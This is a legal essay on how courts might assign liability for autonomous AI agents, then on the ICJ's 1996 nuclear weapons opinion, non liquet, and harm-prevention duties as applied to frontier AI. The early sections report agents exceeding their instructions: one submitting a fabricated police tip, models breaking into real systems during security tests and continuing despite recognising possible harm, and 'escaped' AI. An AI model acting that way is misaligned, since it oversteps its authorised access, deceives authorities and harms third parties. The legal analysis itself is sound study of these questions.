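The old English rule on straying cattle may be an even better match for an agent that gets into someone else's server. A farmer whose cow got into the next field had to pay for the crops it damaged, however good his fence was. In the American West, where ranchers needed open land and fences were expensive, many states reversed this rule and made crop farmers fence the cattle out. Lawmakers have the same choice with agents: they can make operators keep them in, or expect every university and police department to lock them out. The second option is hard to defend when agents can find flaws that a site's own staff missed.

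In 1907 a Georgia court refused to treat cars as ferocious animals, because the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". Anthropic could not rely on that reasoning, since nobody was directing its agent. But unlike an animal, an agent can read instructions, and its developer can retrain every copy overnight. The animal rule also makes the keeper pay, and usually not the breeder. Applied to an agent, it would make the customer pay, although only the developer can change the model.

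### The agent as a tool

If the agent is a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. A well-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the bereavement discount within ninety days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online.

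Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a "remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a page or a chatbot. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees. The case went no further, and the decision does not bind any court.

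The tool comparison fit *Moffatt* easily, because the chatbot did what Air Canada had installed it to do, but did it badly. When a tool does something its user never wanted, the user is liable only for carelessness. As evidence of carelessness in Philadelphia, a claimant could point to the instructions that left out forms and the ten weeks before anyone noticed. Anthropic could answer that no reasonable person would have expected a model to make up a witness statement as a sample task.

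*Law at the Speed of AI* gives claimants a good reply to the defence that an agent was unpredictable. In negligence, the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Companies have published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is now part of the foreseeable risk and not an excuse. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, similarly warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

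This creates a bad incentive. VandeHei and Allen observe that the companies that warn most honestly also produce the most evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. Defence lawyers will argue that the same warnings show how seriously the companies took the danger. Without Anthropic's report on the tip, the police would not have known who sent it. It would be perverse if that report became the main reason for holding the company liable while a competitor that published nothing escaped liability.

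Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is the right test if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Negligence depends on how carefully a company ran its agent, so a company that took every sensible precaution pays nothing. Under strict liability, the company would also have to consider whether running the agent was worth the harm it would sometimes do. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That is a fair reason to introduce strict liability gradually, but it is meant to discourage some use of agents.

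### Whether anyone committed a crime

In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The tip fits that description almost perfectly, but it is hard to find a person who had that knowledge. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the submission until September, and the company says the model seems only to have been producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone. Criminal law does not allow judges to extend the offence to a software company by analogy.

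Computer misuse offences have the same structure. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised. Anyone who tells an agent to break into a server commits these crimes, just as someone who sends a child to steal commits theft. In the United States, a company can be guilty through an employee who commits a crime on its behalf, but at the university no employee had the necessary intent.

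Some of the other incidents show how much can depend on what a person or model believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A human security tester deceived in the same way would have a good defence. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. In a human, that would look like recklessness, which is less than the intent these offences require.

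Testers may find this defence harder to use as incidents accumulate. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, it deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default. Anyone who repeated such a test today would know that a break-in was reasonably likely. Knowing this is not the same as intending a break-in, though courts do treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

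*Operational Agency*, the 2026 paper with the example of copied market reports, suggests treating an AI system's pursuit of a goal as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the care its makers took. This might help a civil court divide responsibility among a developer, a deployer and a user. It would be dangerous in a criminal trial, because the court could treat a model's apparent purpose as proof of what a human intended.

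### Agents that enter websites with the user's permission

The first important American ruling on agents that visit websites for their users concerned Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity argued in effect that the agent had the same permission as the customer it was working for, so Amazon could not block the agent while allowing the customer in. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, found that Amazon would probably win its claim of unauthorised access, because it had refused permission even though the customers had given theirs. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused her order while it considered the case.

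The Ninth Circuit had dealt with a similar dispute in 2016, when a company called Power Ventures used Facebook members' passwords, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stay away. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but is banned from the bank for arriving with a shotgun. His friend's permission does not entitle him to come back. The comparison fits Power Ventures because Facebook had explicitly refused it access, but it is weaker for an agent that nobody has told to leave. It also doesn't help decide whether a shopping assistant is more like the shotgun or a blind customer's reading aid.

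The intent requirement matters less in disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity, because Perplexity designed Comet to visit Amazon and knew that Amazon objected. Nobody at Anthropic, by contrast, planned to visit the university's server. Computer-misuse law therefore works fairly well against companies that defy a website, but it hardly covers companies whose agents do something unexpected.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI that screens job applicants, shows another way the company behind the software might be held liable. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a claim proceed that the software's vendor had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Because the alleged agent was the vendor, a legal person, she did not have to decide the legal status of the software itself.

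### Critics of reasoning by analogy

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof examined similar comparisons for weapons that choose their own targets. Lawyers had likened these systems to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. She accepted that such comparisons help the law reach new technology quickly, but argued that all four misrepresent how independent the systems are, which matters legally. The comparison with ordinary weapons understates their independence, and the other three overstate it. The comparisons also encourage people to imagine a single machine with a body, when a weapon may consist of software spread over many devices. She concluded that lawmakers need to write a new rule where analogy cannot justify extending an old one.

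Her criticism largely applies to Claude too. Comparing it to a tool ignores the choice the model made, and comparing it to an employee assigns it a responsibility it cannot bear. The criticism matters less in civil claims, though. The laws of war attach duties to categories, so a lawyer has to decide whether something is a weapon or a soldier. A judge hearing a claim for damages can apply both an employer's supervision duties and a manufacturer's design duties to the same company.

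*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* would see a danger in that flexibility. If one court treats an agent as a product and another treats it as something like an employee, the law may stop making sense as a whole, which the paper regards as a threat to the rule of law. Some inconsistency seems tolerable, though. Most legal systems treat a dog as property when its owners divorce and as a source of strict liability when it bites, and this has not caused much confusion.

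In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and argued that they influence policy at five stages: how engineers develop a technology, how researchers study its effects, what gets on the regulatory agenda, the terms of the policy debate, and what legislatures and courts decide. By the time a judge chooses an analogy, choices made at the earlier stages may have made one seem natural.

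The vocabulary of the 2026 incidents supports his view. Journalists and lawyers write about "rogue" agents, which makes the model seem at fault and its operator almost uninvolved. Anthropic's term, "persistence", is one that employers use to praise people in references. "The company's test program submitted a false police report" is just as accurate, and it would make most people think immediately of negligence.

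### Tracing an agent to someone who can pay

All four comparisons assume that the victim knows whom to sue. The Philadelphia police received an anonymous tip and learned its origin only because Anthropic told them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the disclosure "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that would record each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Software would check each action against machine-readable legal terms before allowing it, and organisations would admit only registered agents. The police website could then have refused the tip or traced it within minutes. The proposal would do least about the most worrying agents, because people who want to avoid responsibility will not register them, and every public web form would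 need a way to recognise a machine.

Other scholars would make the agent itself answerable. In a passage Brensing quotes, Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent could sue and be sued in its own name if it had assets a court could seize. Under Brensing's own design, an AI system would operate through a company with a limited purpose. A holding company controlled by humans would own that company and bear the ultimate liability. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. This is the kind of legal personhood that the law gives corporations for convenience, and it requires no view about whether the system is conscious.

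The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has objected that entities run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and make crime easier. Limited liability is meant to protect owners from creditors. If Anthropic had run Haiku 4.5 through a small company with a few thousand dollars in the bank, the detained man would have been worse off. Brensing's holding company is meant to prevent this, but then the same people pay as would have paid without the new legal person.

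The idea is more useful for two situations that Brensing takes from researchers at Google DeepMind. An "escaped" AI acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" AI no longer has an owner, for example because the company dissolved. Comparing the agent to an employee or a tool doesn't help when no employer or user is left, but money that someone had to set aside before the agent started work would help. A legislature could require a bond or insurance for this purpose, as it does for cars, without making the agent a person.

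### Whether courts correct poor analogies

Defenders of analogy reply to Crootof and Maas that courts usually revise their first comparison. In 2000 a federal judge in California stopped a price-comparison company from sending automated programs to search eBay. The judge treated the visits as trespass to goods, an old wrong that covers interfering with someone's possessions. On that reasoning, almost any unwelcome visit to a computer could count as trespass. In 2003 the California Supreme Court corrected this reasoning in a case about a former Intel employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. It required proof that the messages had damaged the computers or impaired how they worked, and refused to treat a server like land.

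That took three years, but wiretapping took much longer. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line from outside the house was not a search, because the agents had not entered anyone's property. The Court kept this comparison with physical intrusion until 1967, so for 39 years the Constitution did not protect Americans against such taps.

Courts can correct an analogy only if a case goes far enough, and few of the early AI cases have. *Garcia* was settled, and *Moffatt* went no further than a small-claims tribunal. The American sociologist of law Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a party which expects many similar lawsuits can settle those likely to produce a bad precedent and fight the rest. AI companies are in that position, while most people harmed by an agent will sue only once. A state government is harder to persuade to settle quietly. On 16 November 2026 California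 sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that it attributes to the company's agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That theory depends on the company's conduct, so a court could decide the case without settling what an AI agent resembles.

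## The view that a court may say the law has no answer

The court hearing California's case against OpenAI can decide whether the company was careless without deciding what an AI agent resembles, just as Judge Lin decided Anthropic's case without ruling on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice could not avoid its question in this way in 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits nuclear weapons, and the judges had no dispute between parties to settle instead. On the hardest part of the question, they replied that they could not say. Many lawyers regard this as the only clear *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no answer, in the Court's history. Others deny that it was one, or that the Court had any right to make it.

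### The question the General Assembly asked

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is an advisory opinion, which affects almost every argument about it. When one state sues another, both must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and both must obey the judgment. An advisory opinion instead answers a legal question from the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body. Governments may submit arguments, but none is a party, so none can win or lose, and the opinion is not binding.

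Peace groups had campaigned for the request since 1992. The World Health Organization asked first, in 1993, but the Court held that it had no jurisdiction to answer. In December 1994 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 43 to ask whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted" by international law. Twenty-eight governments filed written statements. At the hearings a year later, the mayor of Hiroshima spoke in Japan's delegation. A woman from Rongelap, an atoll contaminated by fallout from an American test in 1954, spoke in the delegation of the Marshall Islands.

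The United States, Britain, France and several other countries urged the Court not to answer. The Americans called the question vague and abstract and said a reply might undermine progress on disarmament. Some governments added that the judges would have to make new law. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer, and said they would state the existing law without legislating. They noted that agreeing to reply did not guarantee a "complete answer".

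### How the judges looked for a rule

Some governments objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that states needed permission. They cited the Lotus judgment and the 1986 ruling on armaments to argue that states may use nuclear weapons unless a rule forbids it. Their opponents replied that Lotus had little to do with such a case and that the 1986 ruling concerned possessing weapons, not using them.

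The Court declined to settle the argument about the burden of proof. The judges thought it was "without particular significance" because every nuclear power that appeared had accepted that the law of armed conflict limited what it could do. Later in the opinion, however, they more or less adopted one side, writing that no rule makes the legality of a weapon depend on a specific authorisation, and that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them. *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, a book chapter comparing the two cases, concludes that the Court followed its predecessor's 1927 judgment on this point.

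The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorised the threat or use of nuclear weapons. By eleven votes to three, they also found no "comprehensive and universal" prohibition. Some governments had argued that older treaties banning poisoned weapons covered nuclear weapons. The judges answered that states had always applied those treaties to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had banned biological weapons in a 1972 treaty and chemical weapons in a 1993 treaty, but had no such treaty for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers had promised not to use them against the members of some regional treaties, but had reserved exceptions, to which none of the members had objected.

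Custom did not settle the question either. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and governments that thought the weapons illegal took this as evidence of a legal duty not to use them. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately not arisen. France had met the same problem in the Lotus case, when it could not show that states had held back out of duty.

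That left the general rules on armed conflict, which bar states from attacking civilians, using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. Most of these rules are older than nuclear weapons, but the judges held that they apply to all weapons, including "those of the future". The judges also relied on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war when no treaty covers the case. The judges called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

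The judges had plenty of law to apply, and they thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with it. Britain had suggested that some nuclear attacks, such as a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas, might kill few civilians. The judges replied that no government defending such limited use had specified when it would be justified, or whether it would escalate. But they could not be certain that every use would break the rules. They also said they could not ignore a state's right to survive, or the policy of nuclear deterrence that many governments had followed for decades.

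### Seven votes to seven

In paragraph 105(2)(E) of their opinion, the judges found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But they wrote that they "cannot conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful or unlawful for a state defending itself in an extreme situation that threatened its "very survival".

The fourteen judges split evenly, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried the paragraph with his casting vote, as Max Huber had done in the Lotus case. The even split is misleading, because the judges had to vote on both sentences together and the seven opponents disagreed with one another. Three of them thought the law already forbade nuclear weapons. Another thought the Court should have openly recognised deterrence as lawful. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* accepts much of the reasoning but rejects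 the final holding. Even one of the seven supporters, Géza Herczegh, believed humanitarian law prohibited the weapons without exception, but he voted for the paragraph because he did not want to seem to reject its first sentence. At most six of the fourteen judges, then, thought the law had no answer.

### Whether silence left states free

Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, reached the conclusion the nuclear powers wanted, that if the law gives no guidance in an extreme case, "States remain free to act as they intend". He reasoned that international law comes from the consent of states and that weapons treaties always take the form of prohibitions. He also thought no legal system could deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its own existence. He therefore read the paragraph as implicitly accepting nuclear deterrence, and voted against it only because it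 did not say so openly.

Bedjaoui insisted on the opposite, that governments should not treat the Court's inability to decide as permission. In a declaration attached to the opinion, he wrote that the judges in the 1927 Lotus case had given a green light because they found no reason for a red one, whereas his Court had given no signal either way. He thought the Lotus judgment belonged to an age when states had few common institutions and the law only kept them from interfering with one another.

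Bedjaoui's reading is closer to the Court's words, since judges who cannot say whether an act is lawful have not said that it is. But he did not say what a government should conclude when it faces the decision. Guillaume could also point to the Court's own statement that a weapon needs no authorisation, which was the premise of his argument, although the Court refused to draw his conclusion from it.

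In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996), the Guyanese judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen gave the most thorough reply to Guillaume. He denied that there could be a *non liquet* at all. He argued that either states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, or, at least for acts of this kind, they may do only what it authorises. If the law contains no rule about nuclear weapons, states may use them under the first principle but not under the second. Either principle gives an answer, so the judges should have chosen between them.

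He chose the second for acts that could destroy humanity. Sovereignty, he argued, exists only within a community of coexisting states, so it cannot include a right to destroy that community. Whatever the judges of 1927 had decided about a collision at sea, the other states would still have been there the next day. He also offered three routes for judges who wanted to keep the Lotus principle:

- A nuclear war would destroy neutral countries, which self-defence cannot justify, so the UN Charter's ban on force applies.
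- The Charter assumes that civilisation will continue, so it implicitly prohibits acts that would end it.
- The freedom to do what no rule forbids does not extend to acts that by their nature nobody could have a right to do.

Shahabuddeen illustrated the danger of the permissive default with a story from Herodotus. King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They replied that they knew of no law that allowed it, but there was certainly a law allowing the king to do as he pleased.

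His argument depends on the claim that any use of a nuclear weapon, even a small weapon used against a submarine, carries some risk of ending civilisation. He admitted that the risk varies, but said it is always large enough for the international community to reject. He could cite much evidence for that rejection, including treaties in which the nuclear powers acknowledged that nuclear war would devastate all mankind. Without such agreement about the danger, a judge who used his reasoning would be relying on a personal estimate of the risk.

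### Whether judges may leave a question open

Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, thought the Court had not done its job. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, she wrote that *non liquet* was "no part of the Court's jurisprudence". She accepted that the rules of armed conflict are broad and raise further questions, but said that courts exist to work out what such rules mean in particular situations. In her view, if the difficulty was a conflict between humanitarian law and self-defence, the judges should have decided which prevailed and explained why. International law has many competing rules, such as the rule that states must keep their treaties and the rules that let them end treaties on certain grounds.

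Her own analysis shows roughly what an answer might have looked like. A state may not attack a military target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For nuclear weapons, she reasoned, the advantage would have to concern the survival of a state or sparing its population vast and severe suffering, and there would have to be no other way to destroy the target. This test does not settle whether any particular attack would pass, but a government's lawyers could apply it.

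She also pointed out that by leaving extreme self-defence open after finding that nuclear weapons generally violate humanitarian law, the judges implied that a state might lawfully violate that law to survive. No nuclear power had claimed this, and all had accepted that any use must comply with both humanitarian law and the law of self-defence.

In *Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin*, the Russian judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the Court, saying that the debate about *non liquet* had almost entirely concerned binding cases, where two states need their dispute settled. He argued that an advisory court has only to describe the law, so it should report a gap and not fill it. He cited Lauterpacht, who defended the duty to decide but had written that apparent indecision in an advisory opinion may be better than "a deceptive clarity".

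He gave practical reasons too. The governments that urged the Court to be bold had also told it not to act as a legislator. States had banned other weapons of mass destruction by treaty, which suggested that they thought treaties were the right method. He doubted that a ban deduced by judges would have much authority while states disagreed so deeply. He compared a total ban to an unfinished building. The materials were there, he said, but many of the builders objected, and the states themselves had to complete it.

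Shahabuddeen and Higgins denied that advisory proceedings change the judges' task. The law is the same whoever asks about it, and Higgins thought the Court's role was to apply general principles in both kinds of proceedings. But a judge who finds no rule in a lawsuit can dismiss the claim, whereas an advisory request has no claimant, as Quane (2014) points out in *Silence in International Law*, so nobody can lose by default. Lauterpacht thought judges could rewrite any request as a claim, but in 1996 the answer would have depended on how they wrote it. The opponents of nuclear weapons would have lost if they had needed to prove a ban, and the nuclear powers might have lost if they had needed to prove a right.

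Vereshchetin's worry about authority is a good reason not to announce a total ban that half the world's military power rejects. But Higgins wanted the judges to explain the conditions that existing rules impose, not to announce a total ban, and Vereshchetin gave no reason why they could not have explained them. Her criticism seems stronger on this question, where the law was well developed, though his view has more force where judges have little law to develop.

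### Stone's objection to the duty to decide

Vereshchetin relied partly on Julius Stone, an Australian legal scholar who had answered Lauterpacht in 1959. Lauterpacht had called the ban on *non liquet* "one of the most undisputably established rules of positive international law". In *Non Liquet and the Function of Law in the International Community*, Stone tested that claim against the practice of courts and arbitrators. Vereshchetin quoted Stone's conclusion that the ban "may not be fully sustained by any evidence yet offered".

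Like France's evidence in 1927, the record of arbitrators always deciding shows a habit without showing that they believed refusing was forbidden. States set up most of these tribunals to settle a single dispute, so the arbitrators had good reason to find a way to do it.

Stone also thought that a duty to fill every gap hides the choices judges make. Lauterpacht believed that judges could extend existing principles to new situations. Stone replied that several principles are often available and lead to different rules, so a court that extends one of them makes a "law-creating choice". He found this more troubling in international law, where no legislature can overrule the judges. Quane notes that the French lawyer Prosper Weil regarded developing the law as an ordinary part of judging. Lauterpacht's answer was that states consent to judges developing the law when they accept a court's jurisdiction.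 That does not help much with advisory opinions, which the General Assembly can request over the objections of the states most affected.

Stone's argument is best understood as a defence of candour, and he did not claim that courts should usually decline to rule. A judge who announces that the law is incomplete at least lets everyone see that someone still has to choose. But a *non liquet* can also hide a choice, because refusing to rule favours one side.

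The French lawyer Lucien Siorat offered a more precise rule in 1958. He distinguished gaps that states leave by accident from gaps that exist because states have considered the question and cannot agree. He thought a court *must* declare a *non liquet* in the second case. Nuclear weapons are a good example of that case. Quane adds that a *non liquet* makes less sense when a new rule is about to form, because judges who describe only the current law may mislead people about where it is going.

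### Whether a true *non liquet* is possible

Stone and Lauterpacht argued about whether courts may declare that the law has a gap. In a 1999 chapter, *Non Liquet and the Incompleteness of International Law*, the American international lawyer Daniel Bodansky addressed the prior question of whether the law has gaps at all. The answer depends largely on whether the law includes a closure rule like the Lotus presumption, which he and others call the residual negative principle. If it does, a court can always answer, so a ban on *non liquet* is unnecessary.

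Dekker and Werner (1999) also argued that the debate about whether courts may declare a *non liquet* depends on whether such a closure rule exists, which they doubted. Quane lists them among the writers who think the 1996 opinion was a true *non liquet*, and Bodansky among those who did not accept that it clearly was.

Shahabuddeen's argument has the same weak point. He said that one of two defaults must apply, so the law always gives an answer. But the judges in 1996 disagreed about the default at least as much as about nuclear weapons, and if neither default has a source in treaty or custom, the law does not decide which one applies.

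The closure rule, that whatever is not prohibited is allowed, would not have settled the 1996 question on nuclear weapons anyway. It applies where the law is silent, but the judges had a developed body of humanitarian law, a right of self-defence, and doubts about which prevailed when the two conflicted. Bedjaoui wrote of "a head-on collision of fundamental principles". The rule gives no help until someone has decided whether humanitarian law prohibits the act. Guillaume's inference that states are free to act where the law is silent therefore seems to rest on a mistaken description of the problem. A court could accept the closure rule and still be unable to resolve a conflict between rules or interpret a vague one.

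Some of the disagreement also comes from the phrase itself, which can mean that the law is incomplete or that the judges do not know enough to apply it. In the second century the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, sitting as a judge, got out of a case about a debt by swearing that the matter was not clear to him, because the evidence did not prove the debt. The judges of 1996 mentioned both "the current state of international law" and the facts available to them, and did not say which had stopped them from answering. Higgins thought it was mainly the law, because their doubts about small, precise weapons could not explain the whole paragraph.

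### What happened to disarmament after 1996

Besides reporting a gap in the law, the judges found unanimously, although nobody had asked, that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. They based this on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the nuclear powers had promised such negotiations. They considered disarmament the best way to end the uncertainty about the law, so they left the question to governments and said they had a duty to resolve it.

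Thirty years later, governments have not answered the question the court left open. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from more than 30,000 to about 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia retired Cold War weapons, and there is no sign that the opinion caused this. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which states adopted two months after the opinion, is still not in force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

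In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the duty to negotiate by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against all three because it found that the Marshall Islands had no legal dispute with those countries when it sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

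In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, and it came into force in 2021. Vereshchetin had wanted states to complete such a ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds only countries without the weapons. Cormier and Hood (2026) conclude in *'All Options Are on the Table'* that the rules on nuclear threats are still piecemeal and do not cover every state. An essay on New Paradigms Forum argues that the law has not changed since 1996 and that there is no legal reason to ask the Court again.

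People who needed an answer read the opinion in conflicting ways. In 1999 a Scottish judge acquitted three women who had thrown equipment from a Trident submarine research barge into Loch Goil, partly because she read the opinion as making Britain's nuclear deterrent unlawful. Scotland's highest criminal court held in 2001 that she was wrong. In its 2006 plan to replace the Trident submarines, the British government cited the opinion as rejecting the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. Bedjaoui had warned against treating the Court's uncertainty as permission, but a government would naturally use it that way.

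A firmer opinion might have changed little. A ruling that nuclear weapons were illegal would not have bound the nuclear powers, and none of them was likely to disarm on a court's advice. A *non liquet* probably does more harm when a practice is just beginning, before governments have built their defence policy around it.

### Putting a question about frontier AI to the Court

Suing the United States or China over AI at the Court would be difficult because neither accepts its compulsory jurisdiction. The advisory route has a large advantage here, since the General Assembly can request an opinion by a majority vote and no country has a veto. Companies cannot take part, though governments could argue on their behalf.

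Suppose the General Assembly asked whether a state may use a weapon that selects and attacks people without human control. As in 1996, the judges could find no specific authorisation and no general ban, and then apply the law of armed conflict, which they have already said covers future weapons. They could hold that a state may not use such a weapon where it cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, and leave governments to show whether a given system can. Because these rules are so well developed, a *non liquet* would be difficult to justify against Higgins's criticism.

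A court could more easily justify saying the law has no answer if the question were whether a state may build, or let companies on its territory build, an AI system that its own developers consider potentially catastrophic. The nearest established rule is the duty not to cause serious harm to other states, which the International Court of Justice confirmed for the environment in 1996. That rule might require a government to take care, but it is unclear whether it could ever require a government not to build. A government that wanted to continue would probably argue that a rival would otherwise build the system first and threaten its survival. The court might well reply that building is generally subject to strict duties, but that it cannot reach a conclusion about a race in which a state's survival is at stake. Some ministers would then take the reply to mean that states remain free to act,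 as Guillaume did with paragraph 105(2)(E).

On Siorat's test, a *non liquet* about building dangerous AI would be premature. States have argued about a nuclear ban since 1946 and failed to agree, but most have never considered whether anyone may build such an AI system, so returning the question to them might do some good. However, no general treaty obliges states to negotiate limits on AI, whereas in 1996 the Court could remind governments of their promise in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate nuclear disarmament.

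An opinion that depended on what current systems can do might also be out of date by the time the court delivered it. The nuclear opinion took nineteen months and a later one on climate change took twenty-eight, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

Drafters could avoid some of this by wording a request carefully. In 1994 the General Assembly asked whether nuclear weapons were permitted in any circumstance, which invited the judges to think of the most extreme one. In its 2023 climate request it asked instead what obligations states have, and in 2025 the Court answered unanimously. If the Court were asked what a government must do before and while a company on its territory trains a dangerous system, the judges would have much less room to say that the law is unclear, even if they could not agree on whether the training should happen at all.

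## The view that silence calls for restraint

The 2025 climate opinion encourages people who think a gap in the law calls for caution, because the judges found duties that did not come from any climate treaty. Lawyers who argue for restraint say that a broader rule already covers the new activity, and seldom claim that silence itself forbids anything. They mainly cite three rules. Customary international law obliges states to prevent significant harm to one another. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. The Martens clause, which the judges relied on in the nuclear weapons opinion, protects people in war where no treaty covers their case.

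### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The duty goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which established that a state may not let factories on its territory seriously injure a neighbour with their fumes. The arbitrators ordered compensation, and in their final award, in 1941, they also set rules for how the company had to run the smelter from then on. They required instruments to measure the fumes and set limits on sulphur dioxide that varied with the season and the weather.

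The duty extends beyond pollution. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the mines that struck two British destroyers, although nobody had proved who laid them. The judges reasoned that Albania watched the strait closely, so it must have known about the mines, and that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

In 2010 the court considered a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed a Finnish company to build on the river it shares with Argentina. The judges held that a government must assess the environmental impact before it authorises a project that may do significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken a river treaty by failing to notify Argentina properly, but Argentina could not show that the mill had polluted the river, so the mill stayed open. The standard is due diligence, the care that can reasonably be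 expected, so a government that took sensible precautions has not broken the duty if an accident happens anyway.

In 2001 the International Law Commission set out the steps in draft articles on hazardous activities. A government should require companies to get its permission, assess the risk before granting it, notify the states that might be harmed, and consult them. If the consultation fails, it may still go ahead, provided it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission counted a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that triggers these steps, which suits arguments about AI. But it limited the articles to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", so they don't cover a financial crash caused by AI.

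### How the judges applied the duty to climate change

The General Assembly had asked the court what states must do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. Several large emitters replied that the climate treaties answered both questions completely. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own emissions target, so if the treaties were the whole law, a government with a weak target would face little legal risk. These states relied on the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, known as *lex specialis*.

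The judges rejected the argument. They held that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two actually conflict, or if the states that made the specific rule meant it to exclude the other. They found neither a conflict nor such an intention. The preamble to the 1992 climate convention recalls that states must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of others. The customary duty therefore applies alongside the treaties, and it also binds governments that have not joined them or have left, such as the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

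The court called the required standard of diligence "stringent" because the threat is so serious. Governments must use the best available science, pass rules that cut emissions, enforce those rules against private operators, and assess the risks of new projects. Richer and more technically capable countries must do more.

ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the passage most relevant to AI, under which a state may be responsible if it did not take the regulatory measures needed to limit the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. The state's own wrong is its failure to regulate, so it could not defend itself by saying that a private firm had done the damage.

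The judges could rely on science that hardly any state was in a position to dispute, because governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. A court asked about AI would not have that advantage. Experts have written several reports on the risks of AI, but governments have not endorsed an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the experts disagree widely.

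### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant for disagreement of this kind. Its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describe several readings of the principle that differ widely.

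On the mildest reading, precaution lets a government defend a safety rule against a trading partner's complaint by relying in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted this in 2001, when Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos.

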